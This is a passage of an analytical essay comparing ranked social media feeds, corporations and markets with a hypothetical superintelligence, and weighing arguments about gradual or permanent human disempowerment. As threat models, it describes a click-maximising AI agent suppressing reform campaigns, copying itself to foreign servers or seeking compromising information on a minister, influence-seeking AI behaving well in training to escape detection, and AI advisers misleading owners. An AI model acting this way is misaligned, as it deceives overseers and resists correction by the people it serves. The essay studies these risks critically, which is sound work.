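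Much of the support for the objection comes from the history of Facebook's 2018 change. Executives chose the goal, and their staff set the points and tested the results. The company learned of the harm before the public did, and earned money while the ranking stayed in place. A factory owner who lets waste run into a river to save money may not want to kill the fish, but nobody would say that the pollution had no controller. Facebook's reluctance in 2020 looks much the same. Treating that reluctance as the unplanned behaviour of a complex system excuses the company more than it deserves.

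In Interrupted Thoughts' *Dumb Skynet* (2025), Modestino draws on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil to argue that people build algorithms, give them power and then treat them as objective to disguise bad policy. For example, a school might tell a teacher that it doesn't want to fire her, but that she missed the algorithm's targets. Yet Modestino doesn't think technology companies intended to shape society as they have. They wanted attention to sell, and machine learning found ways to get it. Companies can therefore be responsible for choosing engagement as a goal even if they didn't choose all its consequences.

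Munger agrees that blaming "the algorithm" suits the platforms, because it suggests that they can direct people's desires, which is what advertisers hope to buy. But Munger thinks the phrase is falsely comforting, because it implies that some human understands the system. If one company's code were the whole problem, regulators could press Zuckerberg to adjust it and life would return to normal. Munger instead blames a wider arrangement of platforms, audiences and counts of likes and views, in which creators learn to produce whatever gets a response. The essay is more a polemic than a test of this idea, but it identifies something that a company can't change by itself.

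*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact way to separate the two positions. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To achieve a goal, someone must keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening until the goal is met, and must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Control is relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level, so a company may control a lower-level process but not a higher-level one that depends on it.

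By this definition, Facebook controlled its ranking but had little control over political debate. It could decide that a comment was worth 30 points, but it learned only months later how publishers and parties had responded, and it could not stop them from adapting to the next rule. Its original goal, more meaningful contact between friends, was partly attainable. People did find posts from close contacts more meaningful, according to one internal memo, but the rewards for comments and reshares outweighed that benefit.

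The experiments on political attitudes also suggest that a well-meaning company would struggle to bring about the social outcome it wanted. Even the rankings that Stray's team designed to reduce hostility had only small effects. An executive who wanted a less divided country would not know which weights to set, and even the best ones available might have little effect.

A company can stop a known harm even if it can't choose the social result. A factory owner can't decide how many fish will live in the river next year, but can stop dumping waste into it. Facebook's change for civic and health posts helped reduce false content, which made it worthwhile whether or not anyone could predict public opinion. A company's ignorance is also partly its own choice. TikTok could count how often its users receive another video on a harmful theme, and it has far better data for this than any outsider.

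Intention is the sense of control most clearly absent. Facebook doesn't seem to have wanted angrier politics, and Twitter's managers had no evident wish for the rightward slant that appeared under them. The reported boost for Musk's posts is one exception. Facebook also lacked foresight when it introduced its new ranking, although its staff learned much about the effects within about a year. Outsiders usually learn less than staff do, and later.

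Companies have the power to change how their platforms rank content, but they often don't use it. Facebook limited one promising change because it might reduce engagement, and a company that acts alone may lose users to its rivals. EU regulators can now hold the largest platforms to account for the risks their feeds create, but they have yet to establish how much a platform must do about its influence on political opinion.

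Premise 4 is therefore true if it means that nobody can reliably predict or choose the combined effect of feeds on society, but false if it means that nobody could reduce a harmful effect once the company knows about it.

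## How diffuse systems compare with a single superintelligence

A platform that finds its feed is doing harm can change the ranking, and the software will not resist. People who fear superintelligence usually imagine a single machine that pursues its own goal, foresees attempts to switch it off and defeats them. Several writers argue that something like this machine already exists, spread across companies, markets, ideologies or feeds. If they are right, ranking systems pose the same kind of danger, and premise 5, that the effects are large and hard to reverse, becomes much easier to believe.

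### Where the machine is supposed to be

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI whose only task is to pick strawberries. It might keep improving itself until it destroyed civilisation and covered the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang suggests that technologists find this plausible because they already know companies that behave this way. He used to find it odd that an AI clever enough to conquer the world would never consider whether that was a good idea, until he realised that corporations don't question their actions either. The people in charge of them could, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

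Chiang thinks the warnings about AI are probably not a trick to distract people from what technology companies do, because Mark Zuckerberg would have gained from such a trick yet was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang takes the fears as sincere but misplaced, and worries more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He later argued that AI programs are unlikely to keep designing better versions of themselves indefinitely, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

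"The Singularity" usually means a future moment when technology transforms human life too quickly for anyone to predict what follows. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that it has already happened, during the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. It left behind markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a vast scale and draw in more and more of the world. Shalizi writes of their "drive" to expand because "purpose" would make them sound too human. He took an early interest in recommenders as smaller, related systems. *Social Media as Windows on the Social Life of the Mind* (2007) proposes studying collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, partly because researchers can experiment on it far more easily than on a whole economy.

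Shalizi and Henry Farrell have since added large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to the family. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) compares language models to prices. A company that makes car batteries needs to know what lithium costs, but not how anyone mines it, because the price condenses much knowledge that nobody holds in full. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing. Farrell thinks that none of these systems is intelligent or makes choices, though all have tendencies that can't be traced to what particular people want. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi adds that markets and states are more closely connected to people than language models are, because they run on living people and not just on what people have written.

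The economist Glen Weyl also finds superintelligence in old institutions, but is much more optimistic about it. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he included corporations, democracies and religions because they can do things that no person could do alone. Japanese factories, for example, gave line workers selected information about the whole production process, which they used to improve their own step. Weyl thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable. Social media feeds complicate this view, since they receive feedback from billions of people, and that feedback contributed to the problems after Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Weyl criticises social media for favouring divisive voices and prefers tools such as Polis, used in Taiwan, which helps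 people see where apparently opposed groups agree.

In a stranger version of the claim, some people who worry about AI argue that ideologies and conspiracy theories, such as communism and QAnon, are already superintelligent creatures that run on human minds. They say these creatures compete for followers and do best when they keep people too stunned to think clearly. On this view, the runaway growth of non-human intelligence has begun without computers, and programmers can't make AI safe while such creatures are shaping the programmers' own goals.

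These accounts disagree about whether diffuse systems can make choices, which matters a great deal when comparing them with a single superintelligence. Farrell denies that markets or language models choose anything, while the creatures made of ideas are said to notice threats and fight back.

### What remains of "Dumb Skynet"

Modestino's essay in Interrupted Thoughts is the version most directly about feeds. In it, Modestino claims that superintelligence is out of reach and that a society can go badly wrong without it.

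Modestino's argument that superintelligence is out of reach depends mainly on how companies build language models. A company trains a model on one set of processors and then runs finished copies on another, and those copies forget each conversation when it ends. Modestino regards the ability to keep learning as the core of human intelligence, and argues that giving it to models already in use would take too much energy and computing power. Without that ability, Modestino sees no way to reach general intelligence.

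Progress in 2026 has made this argument out of date. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the help of AI (Sloan, 2026, *The human voice*). The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. AI can evidently contribute to some of the hardest intellectual work, whether or not it remembers its conversations. Companies can also use what they learn from one model to train the next, so a good deal of learning happens between versions. One proof doesn't make AI superintelligent, but nobody can now dismiss advanced AI just because models stop training before people use them.

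Modestino also argues, more convincingly, that ability differs from power because people decide what to let a machine do. Progress in mathematics doesn't refute this, but an AI that was very good at persuading people or breaking into computers might be able to act without much permission.

The other half of "Dumb Skynet" doesn't depend on any of this. A politician makes an outrageous remark, opponents share it to condemn it, and their posts carry it to people who like the politician for making it. Feeds that reward engagement speed up each step. Other politicians see what works, and eventually a government may choose policies for the attention they attract. Modestino's main example is Donald Trump, whose performances, on this account, have adapted to whatever goes viral. Modestino accepts much of the objection that people still write the posts and that the press sold scandal long before feeds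 existed, but replies that the scale is new and that the people involved can hardly see how far the rewards are steering them.

This account doesn't require a clever machine, so no advance in AI could make it obsolete. However, Modestino proposes how the effects arise without measuring them. Trump was a television star and a tabloid favourite years before Twitter started to rank posts, so he can't have learned all his methods from an algorithm. Ramaswamy and Bailey found that candidates for Congress mostly didn't switch to the subjects that drew the most engagement. In the experiments on feeds, attitudes shifted only slightly. Narrow optimisers can plausibly push politics in a direction nobody chose, but there is no proof that they are enough to misdirect a whole society.

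### Whether the likeness makes superintelligence less frightening

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts much of Chiang's comparison in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and each neglects most of what people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships away from a screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise understand human values and not care about them.

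Alexander objects to using the resemblance between corporations and a superintelligence as a reason to dismiss fears of superintelligence. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. The resemblance even supports the fear, because corporations show that a powerful system can have information about what people value without acting on it, just as stars show that fusion is possible.

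Alexander also distrusts Chiang's psychological explanation, that technologists have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children and decide that she must secretly hate them herself, when in fact the husband has been abusing the children. Explaining why someone holds a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. Besides, the theory Chiang attributes to Silicon Valley came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the technology billionaires took it up later.

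Several of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. That is a fair description of most of the essay, but Chiang also doubts that superintelligence is a real threat. He argues that the idea is so vague that one could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems too abstract for people to understand. Alexander's readers replied that if a superintelligence could take any form, it would be optimistic to assume that most forms are safe. They added that a harmless superintelligence in one laboratory wouldn't prevent a dangerous one in another.

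### A feed ecosystem, a corporation and a superintelligence

Yudkowsky compares corporations with superintelligences ability by ability in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Corporations are superhuman at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Corporations gain much less on work that doesn't divide well. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it would hardly have played better than its strongest player. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against a large number of people who voted on their moves.

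AISafety.info makes a similar comparison using Bostrom's terms. Corporations come closest to "collective" superintelligence, which comes from many minds working together. They lack "speed" superintelligence, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack "quality" superintelligence, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein managed.

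The table adds the "feed ecosystem" to the comparison, meaning the platforms, their ranking software and the people who post and read. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the last column lists what those who fear one think it might be able to do.

| | Feed ecosystem | Corporation | Hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified goal | None overall; each platform has its own mix of targets | Roughly profit, but staff and directors have interests of their own | Possibly one goal, shared by every copy |
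| Planning | The software mostly predicts the next response; engineers look further ahead | Years ahead, about as well as its people can | Possibly far better than any person's |
| Response to opposition | The software has none; the companies do | Lobbies, sues and withholds information | Could foresee opposition and prevent it |
| Self-improvement | Models retrain on new data; engineers redesign them | Slow; it can't redesign the brains of its staff | Could rewrite its own algorithms |
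| Speed | Ranks posts almost at once; social effects may take years | Human speed | Could think and act much faster than people |
| Dependence on human participation | Needs people to post, read and respond | Consists of people | Could end once machines did all the work it needed |
| Ease of detection | Anyone can see a feed, but its effect on society is hard to measure | Has an address and keeps records, but also secrets | Might hide its aims until it was too late |
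| Reversibility | Engineers can change the ranking quickly; habits and followed accounts may last | Courts can fine it or break it up; some harm may remain | Possibly none |

People inside a corporation often prevent it from pursuing profit at any cost. An executive may turn down a lucrative scheme because she could go to prison for it. In a standard example, a superintelligence turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Yudkowsky can just about imagine a board of directors ending up in a position where it would press a button to do that, but most directors would not want to be turned into paperclips themselves. Corporations also face rivals, governments and customers who think about as fast as they do. *The UFAI among us* describes corporations as AIs with human components, but rates them as rather poor ones because they pass information down a hierarchy much better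 than up.

The comparison is less clear for self-improvement. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than a person and try to become more so, for instance by hiring analysts and buying analytic software. This is true, but their improvements haven't set off an intelligence explosion. A nuclear chain reaction grows only if each splitting atom splits more than one other on average. Similarly, a company's self-improvement would accelerate only if each improvement made more than one further improvement possible. Yudkowsky observes that attempts to make a whole company think better tend to end in bureaucracy and internal regulations. A company that used AI to design better AI might escape this limit, and it would then have some of the abilities in the last column.

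Ranked feeds could be worse than a single superintelligence in only one respect, which is that their effects could be harder to detect. If a machine seized power, people would presumably notice eventually, though perhaps too late. Feeds could gradually change a society for decades while researchers disagreed, as they do now, about whether anything had happened. But an effect may also be hard to detect because it is small.

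There might also be many powerful AIs in the future, and no single one would match the last column. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* uses "AI monotheism" for a future in which one AI outgrows the rest and takes all the power, and contrasts it with "AI polytheism". With many capable AIs, each might plan as well as a superintelligence while the group as a whole had no more direction than a feed ecosystem.

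### Optimisation processes and agents

Diffuse systems and a single superintelligence respond differently to opposition because the former are optimisation processes, which repeatedly select for a quantity, while the latter is an agent, which chooses actions by their expected results. Suppose a parliament is considering a law that would require all feeds to be chronological, and supporters of the law post about it every day. Software that ranks posts by expected clicks treats theirs like any others. If their posts are likely to attract clicks, the feed spreads them, even though this helps the campaign to end ranking by clicks.

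If an agent with the goal of maximizing clicks ran the feed instead, it would predict that the law would reduce clicks for years, and it would hide the campaign's posts even if they were popular now. It might also copy itself to a server abroad or look for compromising information about the minister responsible. The first system also selects for clicks, but it has no model of how a law could limit them.

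An auditor could look for this difference by checking whether a feed hides criticism of ranking more than it hides equally popular posts on other subjects. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a manager might have ordered the criticism hidden. The people who run the company that owns a feed plan ahead, and they can resist reform by lobbying ministers or appealing against a ruling, as Meta did in the Netherlands. But unlike a superintelligence, they are people, so courts can punish them and voters can outnumber them.

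In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge writes that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, because they can run through the possibilities in their heads while natural selection has to try everything out in the real world. Someone who wants to stop a trial-and-error process can watch it fail several times and adjust, whereas a good enough planner might succeed at the first attempt.

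An optimisation process can still overcome resistance if it gets enough attempts. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without foreseeing anything, because the bacteria that happen to survive go on to multiply. How far such selection can go depends partly on how faithfully the survivors pass on their traits. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky explains this using an equation by the geneticist George Price:

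change in average trait = covariance of relative fitness and trait

Relative fitness is the number of copies something leaves, divided by the average. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The equation also applies to posts. Suppose half of all posts are angry, and an angry post counts as 1 and a calm one as 0. Angry posts inspire 1.2 imitations each and calm ones 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so if imitators always copy the tone, the share of angry posts rises from 50 to 60 per cent in the next round. If angry posts keep the same advantage in every round, they eventually take over. But if imitators copy the tone only half the time, and otherwise choose a tone at random, the share rises to just 55 per cent in the first round and never exceeds about 59 per cent.

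Yudkowsky uses the equation to argue that corporations don't evolve as animals do. Corporations compete and sometimes go bankrupt, but a company's offshoots may hardly resemble it, so whatever made it successful soon gets lost. DNA passes from parent to child with only about one error in a hundred million letters, so a useful gene can spread through a whole species over hundreds of generations, and another can then build on it. This is how blind selection produces something as complicated as an eye. In a corporation, people design the complicated parts, and bankruptcy only removes some of the failures.

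Posts and ideologies probably change even more as they pass from one person to the next. A feed could select for a simple trait like anger, but it is much less likely to produce an elaborate strategy such as deceiving a regulator for years. The same reasoning counts against the idea that ideologies plan their own defence. In the Crusades, an idea moved huge numbers of people, but popes and kings did the planning.

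A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can do great damage without producing anything complicated. If tiny machines copy themselves until a built-in circuit makes them stop, a single mutation that removes the circuit from one machine would cause a catastrophe, because its descendants would keep multiplying. A general rise in political anger could be a similarly simple harm. The fact that feeds don't plan therefore doesn't prove they are safe, but it does mean that people who try to repair them don't face an opponent who has prepared for the attempt.

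*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI systems as actors in society because systems that rank information and structure people's choices effectively make decisions, even where a human formally has the last word. Feeds fit this description well. But something can be an actor in this sense without having a goal or looking ahead, so calling a feed an actor doesn't imply that it has the abilities that make a superintelligence frightening.

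The worst case with a single superintelligence is that it kills everyone or takes control for good, leaving nobody able to correct the mistake. Feeds by themselves seem able, at worst, to make a society govern itself badly for a long time, perhaps with wars or disasters it would otherwise have avoided. Its people could still change course unless they had lost the ability to by then, which is what writers on gradual disempowerment fear.

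Corporations and feeds show that a system can pursue a measurable target at the expense of what people value, and that the people who notice may not stop it. This is a reason to take superintelligence more seriously, since it would be harder to correct. It doesn't show that superintelligence is harmless or that feeds are equally dangerous. Yudkowsky's Arbital article calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is safe or very unlikely. Likewise, a frightening story about superintelligence doesn't show that feeds do little harm.

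### How one danger could worsen the other

Some people worry about feeds because they worry about superintelligence. Governments are unlikely to prepare for a danger that few voters and officials have heard of. Many people get their news from ranked feeds, and ranking by engagement may push out subjects that are important but dull. If so, a bad ranking rule could indirectly make a disaster more likely, whether from AI, a pandemic or climate change. Feeds might also make political parties or countries more hostile to each other, and so less able to agree on rules for AI.

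Critics of recommenders sometimes illustrate the point with a week in August 2021 when the UN's climate panel published a major report and the footballer Lionel Messi joined Paris Saint-Germain. It isn't a very good example, because the climate report made front pages around the world anyway, and many human editors would have given Messi more space.

The experiments on feeds offer some indirect evidence. Ranking reduced how much politics people saw on Facebook and Instagram, but neither removing the ranking nor adding news to feeds, as Stray's team did, measurably changed what people knew. People may learn the important stories elsewhere, or scroll past them when they appear. Neither experiment was about AI, and neither could have detected a subject disappearing from everyone's attention at once. A better test would show some users more posts about a neglected danger, then ask them months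 later what they knew about it and whether they wanted the government to act.

For superintelligence, the direction of the effect is unclear. A machine that might kill everyone makes a gripping story, and Chiang remarked in 2017 that warnings like Musk's had never been so visible. A feed that rewards engagement might spread such warnings widely and still serve the public badly if it favoured stories about killer robots over the question of who should test a new model.

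Each side also accuses the other of distracting people. Modestino wants the public to ignore talk of future catastrophe and hold companies responsible for the harm their AI is already doing, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls derailing. Both complaints assume that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other. That may be true of a newspaper's front page, but less so of laws. For example, a regulator with the power to see a company's internal tests could use it to examine a feed or a new AI model.

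The companies overlap too, since Google owns both YouTube and the AI laboratory DeepMind. In a comment on Alexander's post, a reader called yodelyak argued that Chiang's complaint about capitalism is part of the case for worrying about AI, and perhaps the main part, because the most likely builders of a superintelligence are companies that care mostly about money. Facebook's slow response to its staff's warnings about the 2018 ranking change gives some reason to agree. Facebook could still change its ranking later, but a company that responded as slowly to warnings about a superintelligence might not be able to correct its mistake.

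## Whether diffuse systems could permanently disempower people

Premise 5 requires effects that are both large and hard to reverse. The experiments on feeds give it little support, because they found small effects and didn't follow people for years. The case for it comes mostly from writers who ask where similar pressures would lead if AI did far more than rank posts.

### Getting what people can measure

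Half of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow failure in which machine learning helps people reach the goals they can measure far more than the goals they can't. Christiano doubts that an AI catastrophe would begin with one powerful machine taking its makers by surprise. In the slower failure, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked.

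Christiano expects measurable targets to serve their purpose for a while and then stop serving it. A police force that has to reduce complaints might begin by preventing crime and end by intimidating people who complain. Companies might go from pleasing their customers to manipulating them.

At first, people notice such problems and fix them, as YouTube did when it stopped ranking videos by clicks. Later in the scenario, the systems become too complicated for people to fix without AI, and the AI that does the fixing has a measurable target of its own. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a while. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano similarly describes the most likely danger as a world where very few people understand the most important fields.

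Facebook's 2018 ranking change resembles the early stage of this scenario but not the final one, because the company's staff still understood the system well enough to propose fixes.

The other half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence, so tests might not reveal it. It could behave well until society depended so heavily on automation that people couldn't recover from a widespread failure. One reader objected that Christiano's wording lets people imagine a decline without violence, when by that stage any army that mattered would consist of machines. If so, control of physical force could make people's loss of power permanent, and ranking systems have no such control.

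### Competition that outlasts any one company

A company that foresaw this might carry on anyway for fear of its rivals. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that tend to play out the same way no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

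In Critch's main story, the "production web", companies adopt software that advises managers, then let it make the decisions because that is faster. Companies that don't fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with each other, and even their own directors can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. Goods are so cheap that competition law, which is based on harm to consumers, offers no way to stop the firms. By the time people realise that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs. Eventually the firms use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The ending is the same in Critch's other versions, where engineers lose their jobs before managers or banks keep up instead of falling behind.

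Suppose, for example, that ten firms have equal shares of a market. Nine automate and grow by 10 per cent a year, while one keeps people in charge and grows by 5 per cent. After 30 years, the firm that kept people in charge has less than 3 per cent of the market. Even if three firms had kept people in charge, they would together have less than a tenth. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safe.

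But the careful firm would also grow to more than four times its original size, so losing market share need not ruin it. A fully automated firm could also still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. Competition explains why firms would automate, but not why their output would stop benefiting people. To explain that, Critch has to assume that training gives the software aims that nobody intended or can read.

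The spread of ranked feeds looks a little like one of Critch's processes, since one platform after another adopted them. Users do penalise some changes, and Stalinski's participants moved some of their time to other sites. But the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested did the platforms little harm, so competitive pressure may be weaker than companies assume. A law such as the Digital Services Act also reduces that pressure, because it binds all the largest platforms in the EU at once.

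### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, combine these concerns into a general argument:

- Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and participation.
- AI can remove that need.
- Competition rewards those who remove it.
- Losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another.

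"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any sudden jump in what AI can do. The paper claims that people have some influence now, but not that present institutions are just.

People exert part of this influence deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the rest without trying. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and its orders fail if enough of them refuse to cooperate.

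Responding to an early version of the paper in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that one person has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, and that she is usually safe because societies seldom unite that way. This is a fair warning against idealizing the past. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that people had influence, which is less than control. Medieval peasants controlled very little, but they had some influence because a lord who let them starve would lose his harvest.

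Earlier machines replaced some kinds of work and left people to do the rest. AI might eventually do nearly all work, including that of officials and soldiers. The closest existing case may be a government that lives on oil revenue and can stay solvent even if it neglects its citizens' productivity. Many such governments are undemocratic. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive when a state needs its taxpayers less, although Norway still needed Norwegians to run its schools, courts and oil rigs.

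Cowen also sees no real argument that enough AIs would collude against humans, and thinks Chinese and American systems are especially unlikely to. This would be a strong reply if the argument for disempowerment depended on a conspiracy, but it depends on competition. Competition can displace people without anyone colluding against them, just as tractors displaced horses on farms.

Cowen's point about ownership is harder to answer. In early 2025 people were already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, cheaply, so Cowen expects that many people will own AI and that there will be "checks and balances forever". Owners would still have an income and some bargaining power after their labour had lost its value. But copying a model doesn't provide the computers, land and electricity needed to run it on a large scale. Ownership also protects people only while courts enforce it. Christiano adds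 that investors might grow rich on paper while their AI advisers misled them about how their money was being used.

The last premise is that these losses spread. A company that no longer needs workers can spend some of its savings on lobbying and advertising, and people without wages can't match that spending. The links between the economy and politics can also work in people's favour. Voters who lose their jobs could elect a government that taxes automated companies, as long as their votes are still counted and the government can collect the tax.

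### Culture and opinion

Ranking systems matter to this argument because they influence culture, the ideas, stories and habits that people pick up from one another. In 1990, a band wrote a pop song, a radio producer decided whether to play it, and listeners either hummed it to their friends or changed the station. Recommenders now make many of the choices that producers made, and generative AI can make the songs. But the listeners are still people, so a song that nobody likes won't spread far.

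Kulveit and colleagues expect large amounts of AI-generated material to change how culture develops, and they worry that AI will exploit human weaknesses. The audience's reactions might not prevent this, because a feed that selects for reactions can spread posts that people would rather not see. Selecting for replies seems to have done this on X. AI could give such a feed far more posts to choose from, so the ones it spreads might provoke people more than anything a human would have thought to write.

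Feeds nevertheless depend on people in a way that an automated factory would not. Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, who pay because users buy things. If users left in large numbers, Meta would lose that income, so users as a group have power over Meta that workers would lose if machines replaced them.

This power is limited. Meta loses almost nothing when one user leaves, but that user loses touch with everyone who stays. A company also has less reason to look after people when it depends on their attention than when it depends on their labour. A firm that needs accountants benefits if people are good at arithmetic, while a platform that sells advertising mainly needs people to keep looking. And if AI agents someday did most people's shopping, advertisers would have less reason to pay for human attention at all.

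Chatbots, unlike feeds, could replace the work of reaching a judgment. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote and does as it suggests has handed over the decision. A chatbot trained on users' approval can score well either by helping them think or by persuading them. The British writers who preferred the AI's exaggerated drafts to more faithful ones rewarded the wrong thing in much the same way.

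People may also become attached to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't talk, and the robots comforted them while their mothers were away. Jedlička suggests that people who grow up with more capable companions might defend AI politically. But people also tend to resist what they feel threatens their freedom, so the same technology might lead some people to rebel. Nobody has evidence on which reaction would be more common over a lifetime.

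Slow cultural change could be hard to reverse if each generation took the last one's opinions as its starting point. In the earlier averaging model, a chatbot at 60 moved average opinion only from 40 to 44, because people stayed attached to their starting views. If children started at 44, their generation would end at 47.2, and after ten generations the average would be nearly 58. Reaching that point would require the chatbot's position to stay fixed for centuries, but companies now replace their models within months.

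Feeds would matter most for premise 5 if they damaged people's ability to notice and correct problems. The experiments on feeds found little sign of this, though they couldn't have detected damage that affected everyone equally, such as a decline in local newspapers or a general loss of patience with long arguments.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Small harms could still add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A "decisive" catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence that turns on people. An "accumulative" one comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Similarly, no single greenhouse gas emission matters much, but together emissions can change the climate irreversibly.

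Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. People can't trust a message from a friend because software can imitate the friend convincingly. AI assistants built into recommender systems steadily pressure each user and adjust to the user's responses, and each success makes the next easier. Criminals break into household devices, small laboratories design new pathogens, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

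Kasirzadeh describes a collapse, whereas the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues could leave people comfortable but powerless. Feeds could plausibly contribute to a collapse even if their effects are small, because a society whose members distrust each other's sources would probably cope worse with a pandemic or an attack on its power grid. But feeds account for only part of the manipulation in Kasirzadeh's scenario. The lost jobs, the pathogens and the attacks on infrastructure require other kinds of AI.

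The evidence for the manipulation is also limited. Kasirzadeh cites earlier work with Evans, which showed that a program could learn to polarise simulated users, but no experiment has shown a deployed feed doing this to real users.

Harms accumulate if they arrive faster than people recover from them. Some effects of ranking evidently fade quickly, such as the anger Piccardi's team measured, while others last longer, such as the changes in whom Gauthier's participants followed. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but expects society to become more fragile overall, and leaves open how much damage would cause a collapse. Without an estimate of that threshold, nobody can tell how close a country is to collapse.

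### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička's main objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues is that people in their scenarios hardly fight back. Jedlička accepts that a gradual loss of control is possible but criticises four assumptions behind the forecasts.

The assumption behind gradual scenarios is that AI will keep improving without serious interruption, but wars, shortages or new laws could delay progress. A delay would give people time to prepare, but it wouldn't refute the scenarios, since AI could still reach the necessary level later.

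These scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, with each harm leading to further harm. Real societies also react against harms. In the case of feeds, Facebook employees proposed changes and Dutch campaigners took Meta to court. These reactions were slow, but they had some effect.

The public may resist being disempowered. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks future protesters may be better organised because AI threatens many highly skilled workers.

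This is a strong objection to any forecast of a quiet decline, but protest doesn't always work. Jedlička concedes that the effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers had bargaining power because studios still needed their scripts. AI that could replace those writers would remove that power, so strikes are likely to work best early on. The objection also applies less to writers on AI who anticipate resistance. Christiano expects popular movements for reform and explains why they might fail, and Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to contain a revolution.

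Jedlička points out that Europe, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, which makes a "global and permanent" loss less likely. Critch describes how these differences might disappear as countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. That could happen, but a country might also accept being poorer to keep people in charge, if its neighbours left it alone.

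Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could change society before the technology arrives, a change Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A rumour that a sound bank is failing can ruin it by making customers withdraw their money, whereas a forecast of disempowerment could lead people to prevent what it predicts. But Jedlička warns that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power for decades, and that people could still lose control of AI permanently. The critique makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that people would prevent disempowerment.

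### What "permanent" requires

A prediction of permanent disempowerment needs stronger evidence than a prediction that machines will do more work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of restoring that influence. This definition excludes delegating decisions to AI, depending on it and temporarily losing control of it. To keep their influence, people need institutions through which they can set the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but they don't have to supervise every action.

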